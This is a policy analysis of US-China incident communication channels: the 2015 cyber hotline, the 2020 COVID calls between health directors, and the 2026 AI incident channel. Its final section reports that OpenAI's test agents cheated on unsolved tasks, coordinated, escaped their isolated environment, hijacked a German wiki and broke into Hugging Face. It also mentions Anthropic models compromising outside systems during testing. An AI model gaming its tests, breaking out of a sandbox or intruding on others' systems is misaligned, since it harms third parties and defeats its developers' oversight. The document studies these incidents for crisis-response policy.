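At their first meeting, in December 2015, the ministers agreed on guidelines for what a request should contain and how quickly the other side should respond. Officials rehearsed hypothetical incidents together the following April. In June they settled the hotline's scope and procedures and planned to test it before September, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* notes that the two sides needed almost nine months to set up even an email link.

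China's police ministry reported in August 2016 that its hotline to the U.S. Department of Homeland Security was running, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. In December the ministers welcomed its launch and decided to "continue to use" it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). The word "continue" suggests somebody had used the line, but perhaps only to test it. Neither government appears to have described a call about a real attack.

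More is known about ordinary requests for help. Lawfare describes a case that began with assistance from the Chinese police and ended with the conviction of a man in Flushing, New York. He ran 18 Chinese-language websites, some of which offered child pornography, and was sentenced to 210 months. Lawfare counts this among the successes before the third dialogue, so the request may not have gone through the 2015 arrangement.

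In October 2017 the Justice Department made another unsuccessful request through the dialogue's procedure, asking Beijing to help investigate and stop hacking by Boyusec, a Chinese cybersecurity firm. Prosecutors had secured an indictment against three men connected with the firm the month before. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that the department had received "no meaningful response" (*DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets*), and it made the charges public.

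Both police forces wanted the Flushing man in prison. The Boyusec case was more awkward for Beijing because private researchers had linked the firm to the Chinese government, although the indictment did not allege state backing, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Three From China Indicted In Hacks*. Chinese officials may also have seen little point in helping an investigation that had already produced charges.

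The part of the arrangement most relevant to AI incidents covered network protection. In December 2016 the two governments proposed to exchange malware samples and malicious internet addresses regularly, tell each other how useful the information had been, and help promptly when an incident affected critical infrastructure. If an AI agent were breaking into hospitals in both countries, defenders would want that information. But the joint summaries record these as plans and give no example of an attack that the exchange helped to stop.

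### How the cyber arrangement lapsed

The Trump administration replaced the ministerial dialogue with a broader one that also covered drugs, fugitives and the return of migrants. At its first session, on 4 October 2017, the ministers kept the hotline for "significant cybersecurity incidents" and hoped to meet again in 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017). The 2017 session seems to have been the last ministerial one.

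Mitchell (2018) reported that by July 2018 the State Department would say only that it might "pursue opportunities for continued dialogue". By then, American trade officials had accused China of breaking the 2015 promise, in a report that helped justify new tariffs. That November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency also said that China was violating the agreement, but that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015. Beijing denied the charge, according to *U.S. accuses China of violating bilateral anti-hacking agreement*. Neither side seems to have announced an end to the hotline, so we can say only that the arrangement lapsed some time after October 2017.

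Some contact on cyber issues may have continued. An American press report described a meeting in December 2024 at which Chinese officials indicated that China was behind attacks on American infrastructure. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the story "complete disinformation" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025). If the press report was accurate, someone leaked a sensitive remark from a private meeting, which would give Chinese officials a reason to say less at the next one.

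Washington has also put other interests ahead of cyber disputes. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that the Trump administration paused planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a large Chinese espionage campaign, in late 2025 because officials feared jeopardizing a trade deal. The threat of sanctions had helped produce the 2015 agreement, but Washington was less willing to use that threat ten years later.

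### What the two health directors told each other

Contact between the disease-control agencies did not depend on such a bargain. Robert Redfield, who directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), knew George Gao, who headed its Chinese counterpart, through an international network of virologists. The US CDC learned on 31 December 2019 of 27 unexplained pneumonia cases linked to a market in Wuhan. Redfield and Gao spoke by 3 January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*.

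Redfield gave the fullest account of their calls in the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Interview of Robert Redfield, M.D.* (2022). He remembered four or five calls that month but was unsure of the dates. Deccan Herald's *25 days that changed the world*, which reprints a New York Times reconstruction, describes what other people in China knew or did at the time.

| Approximate date of call | What Gao told Redfield | What was happening elsewhere in China |
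|---|---|---|
| 31 December to 3 January | There are 27 cases, all from the market, and no evidence of spread between people | Three commercial laboratories have found a coronavirus similar to SARS, which caused an epidemic in 2003 |
| Two or three days later | Details of the 27 cases, which include three apparent family clusters | On 5 January a Shanghai team finishes sequencing the virus, and its centre warns health officials in Beijing |
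| About 8 January | There are hundreds of cases with no link to the market | Wuhan officials tell a team from Beijing that they have found no new cases for days |

The second call shows how it can help when technical experts know each other. Redfield doubted that whole families had caught the virus from the same animal. He also noticed that Gao's agency was counting only pneumonia patients who had been to the market, so it could not have found any others. American doctors had made a similar mistake early in the AIDS epidemic by looking for the disease only in certain groups. Redfield suggested searching elsewhere in Wuhan, and Gao called back, distraught, to report the hundreds of cases. A diplomat would probably not have spotted the flaw. However, this account comes from Redfield himself, two years later, and it reflects well on him.

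The accounts disagree about whether Gao then admitted that people were infecting each other. According to the New York Times reconstruction, Gao said on 8 January that the virus had reached medical workers and was spreading between people. Redfield testified that Gao had seen no infections among hospital staff, and that he had relied only on his own instincts until a case appeared in Thailand in mid-January. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with Redfield's account of the call, so both versions come from him. He testified under questioning but from memory, and neither version is clearly more reliable.

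### What Gao knew and could say

Gao seems to have learned about the outbreak late. Wuhan's hospitals should have reported the cases directly to his agency but did not, and he said he found out from the internet on 30 December. Redfield believed that Gao was "as much in the dark" as he was. However, committee staff showed Redfield a passage from a book by Jeremy Farrar, who led the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, at the time of the outbreak. The passage describes screenshots suggesting that a genomics company had told China's CDC about the virus's sequence on 27 or 28 December. The agency could have received that report without its director seeing it.

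Gao later told Chinese state television that he had never publicly denied human-to-human transmission, according to the South China Morning Post's *China CDC chief defends early outbreak action*. National Review reported that he also said his team had suspected it before they had evidence, because other coronaviruses spread that way. This is hard to reconcile with the confident reassurance Redfield remembers. Gao may have been overconfident at first and later changed his account to make himself look better, or he may have kept to the official position even when talking to a friend.

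He had reason to be careful. China's National Health Commission, which oversees his agency, had told the commercial laboratories to hand over or destroy their samples and to publish only with official approval. On 14 January it held a secret video meeting to prepare health officials across the country. In the instructions it sent afterwards, the commission seemed to assume that the disease was contagious but stated that there was no clear proof of spread between people. The government did not publicly acknowledge such spread until 20 January.

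The virus's genetic sequence became public on 11 January because Zhang Yongzhen, who led the Shanghai team, decided to release it at the risk of offending officials. The US CDC used the sequence to develop a diagnostic test within about two weeks. Committee staff told Redfield that the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the day after he published.

Gao could not accept American help on his own authority either. Redfield offered to send a team, and said that in earlier outbreaks the two agencies would have agreed on it themselves. This time Gao asked for a written offer to send up his chain of command. Gao did not want to be the one asking his government for American help. Redfield sent a formal letter on 6 January and never received an answer. He testified that the US health secretary and President Trump also made the request, and that no invitation followed. Two American experts entered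 China with a World Health Organization team in mid-February, when the country had reported more than 75,000 cases.

Redfield told Congress in May 2020 that the agencies had had "very good interaction", which he contrasted with "the broader government level", according to the South China Morning Post's *US CDC had 'very good interaction' with China after coronavirus outbreak* (2020). But neither he nor Gao raised a public alarm, partly because they shared a mistaken scientific assumption. Gao had told Redfield that the virus resembled SARS, and experts thought such viruses spread poorly between people. American investigators then traced the contacts of the first 14 US cases and found only two infections, which seemed to confirm this.

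### The American posts in Beijing

Before the outbreak, the US CDC had cut its staff in China from 47 to 14. The number of Americans among them fell from eight to three, and the programme for detecting new outbreaks lost all four of its Americans. Greenberg (2020), in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*, notes that the White House did not ask Congress to replace money that was approved after the West African Ebola epidemic and ran out in 2019.

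One of the lost posts was especially important. Linda Quick worked inside China's disease-control agency, training the investigators it sent to outbreaks. She left in July 2019, after learning that her post would end. Bao-Ping Zhu, who once held the job, said governments "could have moved much faster" if someone had been in it, according to Reuters' *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*. Another predecessor, Robert Fontaine, received a high Chinese honour in 2007 for helping to detect clusters of unexplained pneumonia.

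The US CDC denied that the cut had delayed its knowledge of the outbreak. Scott McNabb, a former CDC epidemiologist, also doubted that an American adviser would have made much difference, given how Beijing suppressed information. Quick could not have learned from the Chinese CDC's headquarters what Wuhan's hospitals had failed to report to it. But once investigators reached Wuhan on 31 December, some of her former trainees might have told her about patients with no link to the market. Washington could then have learned of these patients up to a week before Gao's call of about 8 January. American officials might have discounted such informal reports, however, while Gao was still saying the opposite.

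### How far civilian hosting helps

Neither case shows that civilian channels outlast military ones. Beijing stopped cybercrime cooperation in 2014 over charges against its soldiers, and the later cyber dialogue faded as relations worsened over trade and hacking. The health directors did keep talking through a bitter trade dispute, which is some evidence in favour of a civilian host. But they were discussing a disease that threatened both countries, and military officers might have discussed it just as readily.

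A civilian agency puts specialists on the line. Elmgren and Koh favour including China's internet regulator partly because it could pass a warning to technical staff without first sending it up the political chain. Gao's experience suggests that getting information back out is harder. He answered his phone and sent Redfield case details, but his superiors controlled what laboratories could publish and whether foreigners could visit. He also depended on reports from Wuhan, as Beijing had depended on Hainan in 2001. An AI regulator would similarly depend on companies and local officials, who may have reasons to hide a failure.

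A more senior contact alone would not have solved this. Guo, as head of the national police, was far better placed than Gao to get an answer from the Chinese system, but he had little reason to expose hackers who may have been working for the state. Gao wanted American help but could not invite it. If he had already had permission to share case numbers and unconfirmed suspicions when the outbreak began, he could have told Redfield more in the first week, provided that officials in Wuhan had informed him.

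## The AI incident channel agreed in 2026

The AI incident channel came out of trade talks. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads China's trade delegation, met in New York on 20 September 2026 to settle business before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. They also discussed AI, and by the end of that week Xi and President Trump had agreed to set up the channel. By early December neither government appeared to have named an office to run it, defined which events should trigger a message, or announced a test.

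### A first attempt in 2023 and 2024

The two governments had tried to talk about AI once before. Presidents Biden and Xi launched a formal AI dialogue in 2023, the year they met at Woodside, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations were poorly matched. The Americans in charge worked on technology policy at the White House and the State Department, while the leader of the Chinese team ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Beijing also sent people from its technology ministries, but a diplomat who manages relations with the United States tends to treat a question about testing models as part of those relations.

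In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with this result. The statement of principle gave officials no new way to reach each other if a system malfunctioned. The Wall Street Journal reported that the process had produced limited results, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*. The two governments then went two years without formally discussing AI risks.

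### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. Bessent welcomed the model as a revolutionary step that would keep the United States ahead of China, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank in Beijing, published an essay that used Mythos to illustrate how quickly AI was advancing. The essay warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

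Mythos may have helped to bring the two governments back to talks, but the evidence for a direct link is circumstantial. The timing fits, and so does the American agenda. Bessent said the new talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", an obvious worry once a model can break into computer systems. But he had presented Mythos as an advantage over China, not as a reason to negotiate with it, and the Chinese essay discussed several technologies besides AI.

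Before Trump's visit to Beijing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two sides were considering talks on unexpected behaviour by AI models, autonomous weapons, and misuse by groups outside government. Bessent was leading the US side, which was still waiting for Beijing to name his counterpart. China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, had taken part in discussions about setting up the talks.

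At the summit of 13 to 15 May, the two presidents agreed to establish an AI dialogue between their governments. China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue but did not say what it would cover. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep bad actors away from the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Neither statement included an incident channel, although Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University and other Chinese scholars were already calling for one.

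The two governments had other reasons to distrust each other. Shortly before the summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' official accounts of the summit and found that Washington had advertised deals and Beijing a doctrine. In DigiChina's *Forum*, specialists discussed the uncertain promise of the new consultation channels.

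Bessent expected the AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks, or by about 10 July. Neither government seems to have announced a session in that period. The officials who would soon negotiate the incident channel were also struggling to manage their existing disputes. At the end of July, Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) quoted a person familiar with the trade talks as saying that China had continued to "escalate and cause chaos" despite repeated American complaints.

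### The New York talks

The Chinese account of the 20 September meeting, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is about trade and gives AI one sentence at the end. AI was a bigger subject for the Americans. Bessent concentrated on creating the channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

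Less than two weeks earlier, Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). Wanting to win the race is compatible with offering an incident channel, since a government that expects to keep building more powerful systems has reason to want warning of the other side's accidents. But Chinese officials had grounds to wonder whether the offer was meant to help the United States win.

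After New York, Trump had to decide whether to approve the proposal, according to sources cited in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026). He approved it, though he said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House announced the agreement late that night in its list of results. Their description is still partly right, because neither government has published a signed text. The public evidence for the agreement is a few sentences in each government's summary of the visit.

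### Two versions of the same agreement

The American version is in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the Chinese version is in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' sentences in full. The two versions match so closely that the negotiators must have worked from a shared draft.

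| Point | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
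| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |

The most visible difference is the name. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but Beijing kept writing "AI". If the American term is only a new label, the difference has no practical effect. However, researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people, and most dangerous incidents would not involve one. An American official who took the word in that sense could decide that the agreement did not cover a hijacked AI agent in a hospital network.

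The two governments also gave different timing for the next exchange. Washington said "by November", which would allow a conversation in October, while Beijing said "in November". Xinhua called it the "next round", which implies that the two sides counted an earlier meeting as the first, most likely the New York discussion.

The two versions agree on the channel itself, and both describe it as something the governments intend to create. Neither mentions a telephone. The "communication channel" could as easily be a monitored email address or a text link between two offices, although American news reports compared the plan to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

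The Chinese list has eight numbered items. The AI dialogue and channel are seventh, between counter-narcotics and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The planned military memorandum on crisis communication comes in a separate paragraph after the numbered items. Beijing therefore seems to regard the AI channel as part of the civilian relationship, or at least to have negotiated it apart from the military one.

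After the agreement, Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports. A channel for voluntary alerts between two governments is much more limited than either, so his objection need not affect it. The objection might matter more if negotiators tried to add binding duties. On 29 September a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

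### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Chinese list from September mentions neither subject, so both may be American hopes for the agenda.

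Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) also summarizes him as saying that either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". This most naturally means that each government would report trouble with models from its own country. For example, Washington would tell Beijing if an American model had escaped its developer's control.

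That arrangement suits an incident whose origin is known from the start, but it works less well for an AI agent of unknown origin, because neither government could be sure that the model was its own to report. The victim may also find the problem first. If American hospitals detected an intrusion by what looked like a Chinese model, Washington would want to ask Beijing about it rather than issue an alert, and Bessent's description does not obviously provide for such questions.

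Accounts of the speech differ slightly on how far the work had got. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times says the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, while Newsroom America lists it among the things they expected to do. By either account, the channel was not yet operating nine days before the presidents met again.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, alongside unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. The day before they met, Xi had argued for cooperation on AI, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026).

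The main AI result concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the scope inconsistently, first as "any military decisions" and then as "major military actions". The second phrase would leave out a patrol drone that strays or a defensive system that fires at the wrong target, and smaller failures like these are more likely to prompt an urgent call. He did not mention the incident channel in the published account of the interview.

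BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety. The site mainly aggregates other outlets' news, and Reuters' account of Bessent's interview doesn't mention such an agreement. "Minimum guardrails" may be a looser description of the understanding about military decisions. BigGo Finance also reported that Trump and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it, which would mean no progress on defining terms since September. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) listed agreements on energy and nuclear risks, reached with Putin present.

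It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December, neither appeared to have reported a meeting of officials separate from the Shenzhen summit. Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. Officials may also have met without announcing it.

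If the presidents' conversation was the only exchange, it probably did little to advance the channel. Presidents can endorse a channel, but officials still have to agree on contact details, working languages and a procedure for calls at night. The cybercrime hotline took almost a year to start running after Obama and Xi agreed on it, so a gap of ten weeks since September is unremarkable. But officials met several times during that year, which makes the lack of meetings this time more worrying than the lack of a working hotline.

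Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. They also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce there, so they will again have to divide their attention between the channel and trade.

### A channel negotiated by the Treasury

The Treasury is an unusual choice to lead talks about AI emergencies because it does not develop AI models, test them for dangerous abilities, or have a role in commanding American forces. Its advantage is that Bessent attends the presidents' meetings and deals directly with a vice premier, whereas the 2024 dialogue relied on officials several levels lower. He could put the channel on the agenda in New York and have both presidents' approval within days.

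Economic talks are also somewhat protected from disputes over security. When Beijing cut contacts over Taiwan in August 2022, it did not include trade talks. Beijing wants lower tariffs and access to American technology, so it has more to lose by walking out of economic talks than by cancelling a meeting about drug smuggling.

However, trade disputes could also disrupt the AI talks. The cyber dialogue of 2015 faded as the two countries moved towards a tariff war, and the complaints of July 2026 were about economic measures. If the next trade dispute led Bessent and He to stop meeting, the AI talks would lose their negotiators. Either side could also use the channel as a bargaining chip, for instance by delaying work on it until the other gave way on tariffs. Both risks would be smaller once specialists could run the channel without the trade negotiators.

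Another difficulty is that Bessent doesn't control all of American policy on AI and China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures extended to data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he played down their differences after the summit.

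The meeting went ahead anyway, and Xi proposed cooperation on AI. This is mildly encouraging, because Beijing did not make the AI talks conditional on easier access to chips, at least in public. But it is weak evidence of how a working channel would fare, because both presidents had their own reasons for wanting the summit and there was no AI hotline for Beijing to leave unanswered.

The chip dispute's larger effect may be on what each government is willing to report. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. If a Chinese developer then lost control of a model, an alert from Beijing would give American officials evidence for the argument that Chinese AI is dangerous, and perhaps for tighter restrictions on chips. Chinese officials could reasonably prefer to stay quiet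 and hope to contain the problem.

Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, expressed a related fear on 14 May, during the Beijing summit. She supported mutual reporting of safety incidents but wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into compliance rules that Washington had written alone. An American official would likewise worry about telling Beijing that a model was vulnerable or had been stolen, because the White House has accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI on a large scale. Neither government has said publicly that it would not use an alert against the sender.

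### The unsettled terms

The public statements establish that both presidents want a channel to warn of serious incidents, but they leave most of the working details open.

| Term | What officials have said | What they have not made public |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Serious incidents"; the original American proposal concerned threats to national security | A definition, a threshold or examples |
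| Operators | Bessent led the American negotiators and He the Chinese delegation | The host agency on either side, its staff, and whether anyone is on duty at night |
| Form | A "direct" and "bilateral" channel | Whether it carries voice or text, and in which language |
| Reply time | Alerts should be prompt | Whether the receiver must acknowledge an alert, and how soon |
| Military systems | Humans should be involved in major military actions, by Bessent's account | Whether a malfunctioning weapon falls under this channel or a military one |
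| After an alert | Nothing specific | Any duty to send updates, investigate, help or keep the information confidential |
| Start | The two sides have agreed to establish it | An opening date or a first test |

Some of these details may exist in private. Governments have good reasons not to publish the address of an emergency link, and the American and Chinese defence ministries did not write down a detailed procedure for their telephone link until seven years after agreeing to it. An undisclosed threshold can work if the people on both ends know it. But Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and cited by EconoTimes, argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice.

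A recent case shows why the trigger is hard to define. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. The harm was minor, but the incident showed that a model under test could get into a foreign government's system, which might deserve a message to any country whose systems the same model could reach. The American proposal in New York set the threshold at a national security threat, which would probably have excluded this incident. Bessent's later phrase, "serious incidents", could be read to include or exclude it.

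A high reporting threshold would keep trivial alerts off the channel, and each message would get attention because messages were rare. But officials would get little practice, and the first real alert might reach people who had never handled one. A low threshold would give officials more practice but also lead to more embarrassing disclosures, which both governments have reason to avoid. The negotiators could reduce this tradeoff by adding routine test messages.

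Who runs the channel affects how fast a message can travel. If the Treasury hosted the American end, an alert from Beijing would arrive at an economic ministry, which would then have to find specialists to judge it. On the Chinese side, a message to He's office would reach someone close to the top leadership but far from the engineers. No official has said that either office will host the channel, and the negotiators may hand it over to technical agencies. Nobody outside the talks can yet tell which official would receive an alert, or whether that person could answer it without asking a superior.

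The largest gap in the AI channel is its unclear coverage of military systems. Bessent referred to a nation's "models" when describing the channel, which fits a chatbot or an AI agent better than a weapon with AI inside it. The channel and the planned military memorandum come from the same summit, and a drone swarm that malfunctioned in the South China Sea could plausibly fall under both or neither. Military officers might leave the explanation to the civilian channel while civilian officials waited for the officers to give it. Each government could prevent this by telling its own officials which channel to use first, without needing the other's consent.

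The lack of any stated duty after an alert matters less for the first message, which could be useful without one because a warning that names the model and describes its behaviour lets the other side begin looking for it. Problems would come with the second message, when the receiving government would want to know whether the developer had regained control and the sender, by then under pressure at home, might prefer to say no more.

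## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in as a test of an AI channel

About ten weeks before Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share AI models and datasets. Both companies are American, so the incident did not test any link with Beijing. But OpenAI and outside investigators have published dates that show how long it took before anyone knew enough to write a useful warning.

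### From the first signs to the public account

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards and put the models, running as agents, in a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Without any human telling them to, they found one another, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face because they thought it held material about the test. About 1,200 agents shared an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

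Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses an earlier message board and reaches the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert leads to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5–7 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, repair it, and let testing resume | OpenAI's security staff |
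| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, at some point before 16 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent it cannot identify | Law enforcement and the public |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the connection | Both companies |
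| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish full reports | The public |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise that its own models were responsible. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. METR could not check this because the agreed scope of its investigation ended on 13 July and excluded OpenAI's response. The dates when OpenAI's staff learned things therefore come mainly from the company's own account.

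The two companies settled the matter on 20 July by comparing what they had found. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies had also been in touch three days earlier, but OpenAI was then asking, as a customer, whether the attack had exposed its data.

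It is less clear when the US government learned who was responsible. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July but did not know the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED's account of the statement, in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, gives no date for this. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were still asking OpenAI for a briefing.

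### If the agents had broken into Chinese networks

Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was responsible for the break-in but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Suppose the agents had identified a Chinese platform as holding what they were looking for and had broken into it on the same dates. Its owner might have been in the same position, and Chinese investigators would have seen an attack passing through American internet services. Washington could not have warned them, because OpenAI did not yet know.

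For about a week, then, only Beijing would have had a reason to use the channel, and its first message would have been a question. American officials could have passed the question, along with the stolen credentials and server names, to the few companies with models this capable. OpenAI made the connection within about a day of its alert on 19 July. A question on 14 July might have led to the answer several days sooner, although OpenAI did not suspect its own models even after Hugging Face's announcement. To ask, Beijing would have had to give evidence of a successful intrusion to the government it was most likely to suspect.

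The Chinese owner might not have noticed. In late July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during testing, beginning in April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the three had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them. In a case like that, the American side would have to send the first message.

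OpenAI's agents did cross a border that spring, when they took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. Seetharaman and Satter reported on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI officials had known about the takeover for weeks and kept it quiet. European law requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Beijing has no comparable legal power to make an American developer report an incident.

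### Two ways to pass on the warning

Once OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a warning to China would have had to go from the company to an American agency, then to a Chinese agency, and then to an engineer who could use it. The engineer's answer would have had to return the same way. The table compares two versions of this chain. In one, officials at each stage wait for their superiors' approval. In the other, both governments have authorized duty staff in advance to send basic facts, acknowledge them and pass them on.

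The figures are illustrative. Two have some basis in the record, since OpenAI took about a day to announce the connection after finding it, and the Defense Telephone Link (DTL) procedure allows 24 hours to accept or decline a call. The rest are invented.

| Step | Serial clearance, hours (running total) | Pre-delegated authority, hours (running total) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI informs a US agency | 24 (24) | 2 (2) |
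| The US agency sends a notification to Beijing | 36 (60) | 1 (3) |
| The Chinese agency acknowledges it | 24 (84) | 0.5 (3.5) |
| An engineer at the affected network receives it | 12 (96) | 1 (4.5) |
| The engineer checks it against the network's records | 6 (102) | 6 (10.5) |
| The answer reaches the US agency | 36 (138) | 1 (11.5) |
| OpenAI's engineers receive the answer | 6 (144) | 0.5 (12) |

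On these assumptions, the round trip takes six days with serial clearance and 12 hours without it. The engineer's work takes six hours either way.

With serial clearance, the Chinese engineer would also have received the official warning on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's public announcement. The warning could still have been useful if it contained details the company had not published, such as which accounts the agents had used. But Beijing would have learned from a company blog that an American model was responsible, and then waited days for Washington to confirm it.

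Beijing might accept pre-delegated authority for the acknowledgement but insist on clearing the substantive reply. If that clearance took 36 hours, the round trip would grow from 12 hours to 47. The acknowledgement would still arrive after three and a half hours, and the engineer would still have the warning an hour after that. Because the outward message provides most of the protection, a government can keep control of its reply with fairly little added risk to its own networks.

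Neither version of the channel would have shortened the nine days before OpenAI knew. Counting from 11 July, the Chinese engineer would have received the warning after about nine days with pre-delegated authority and 13 with serial clearance. Better detection at OpenAI could have saved more time than any diplomatic arrangement.

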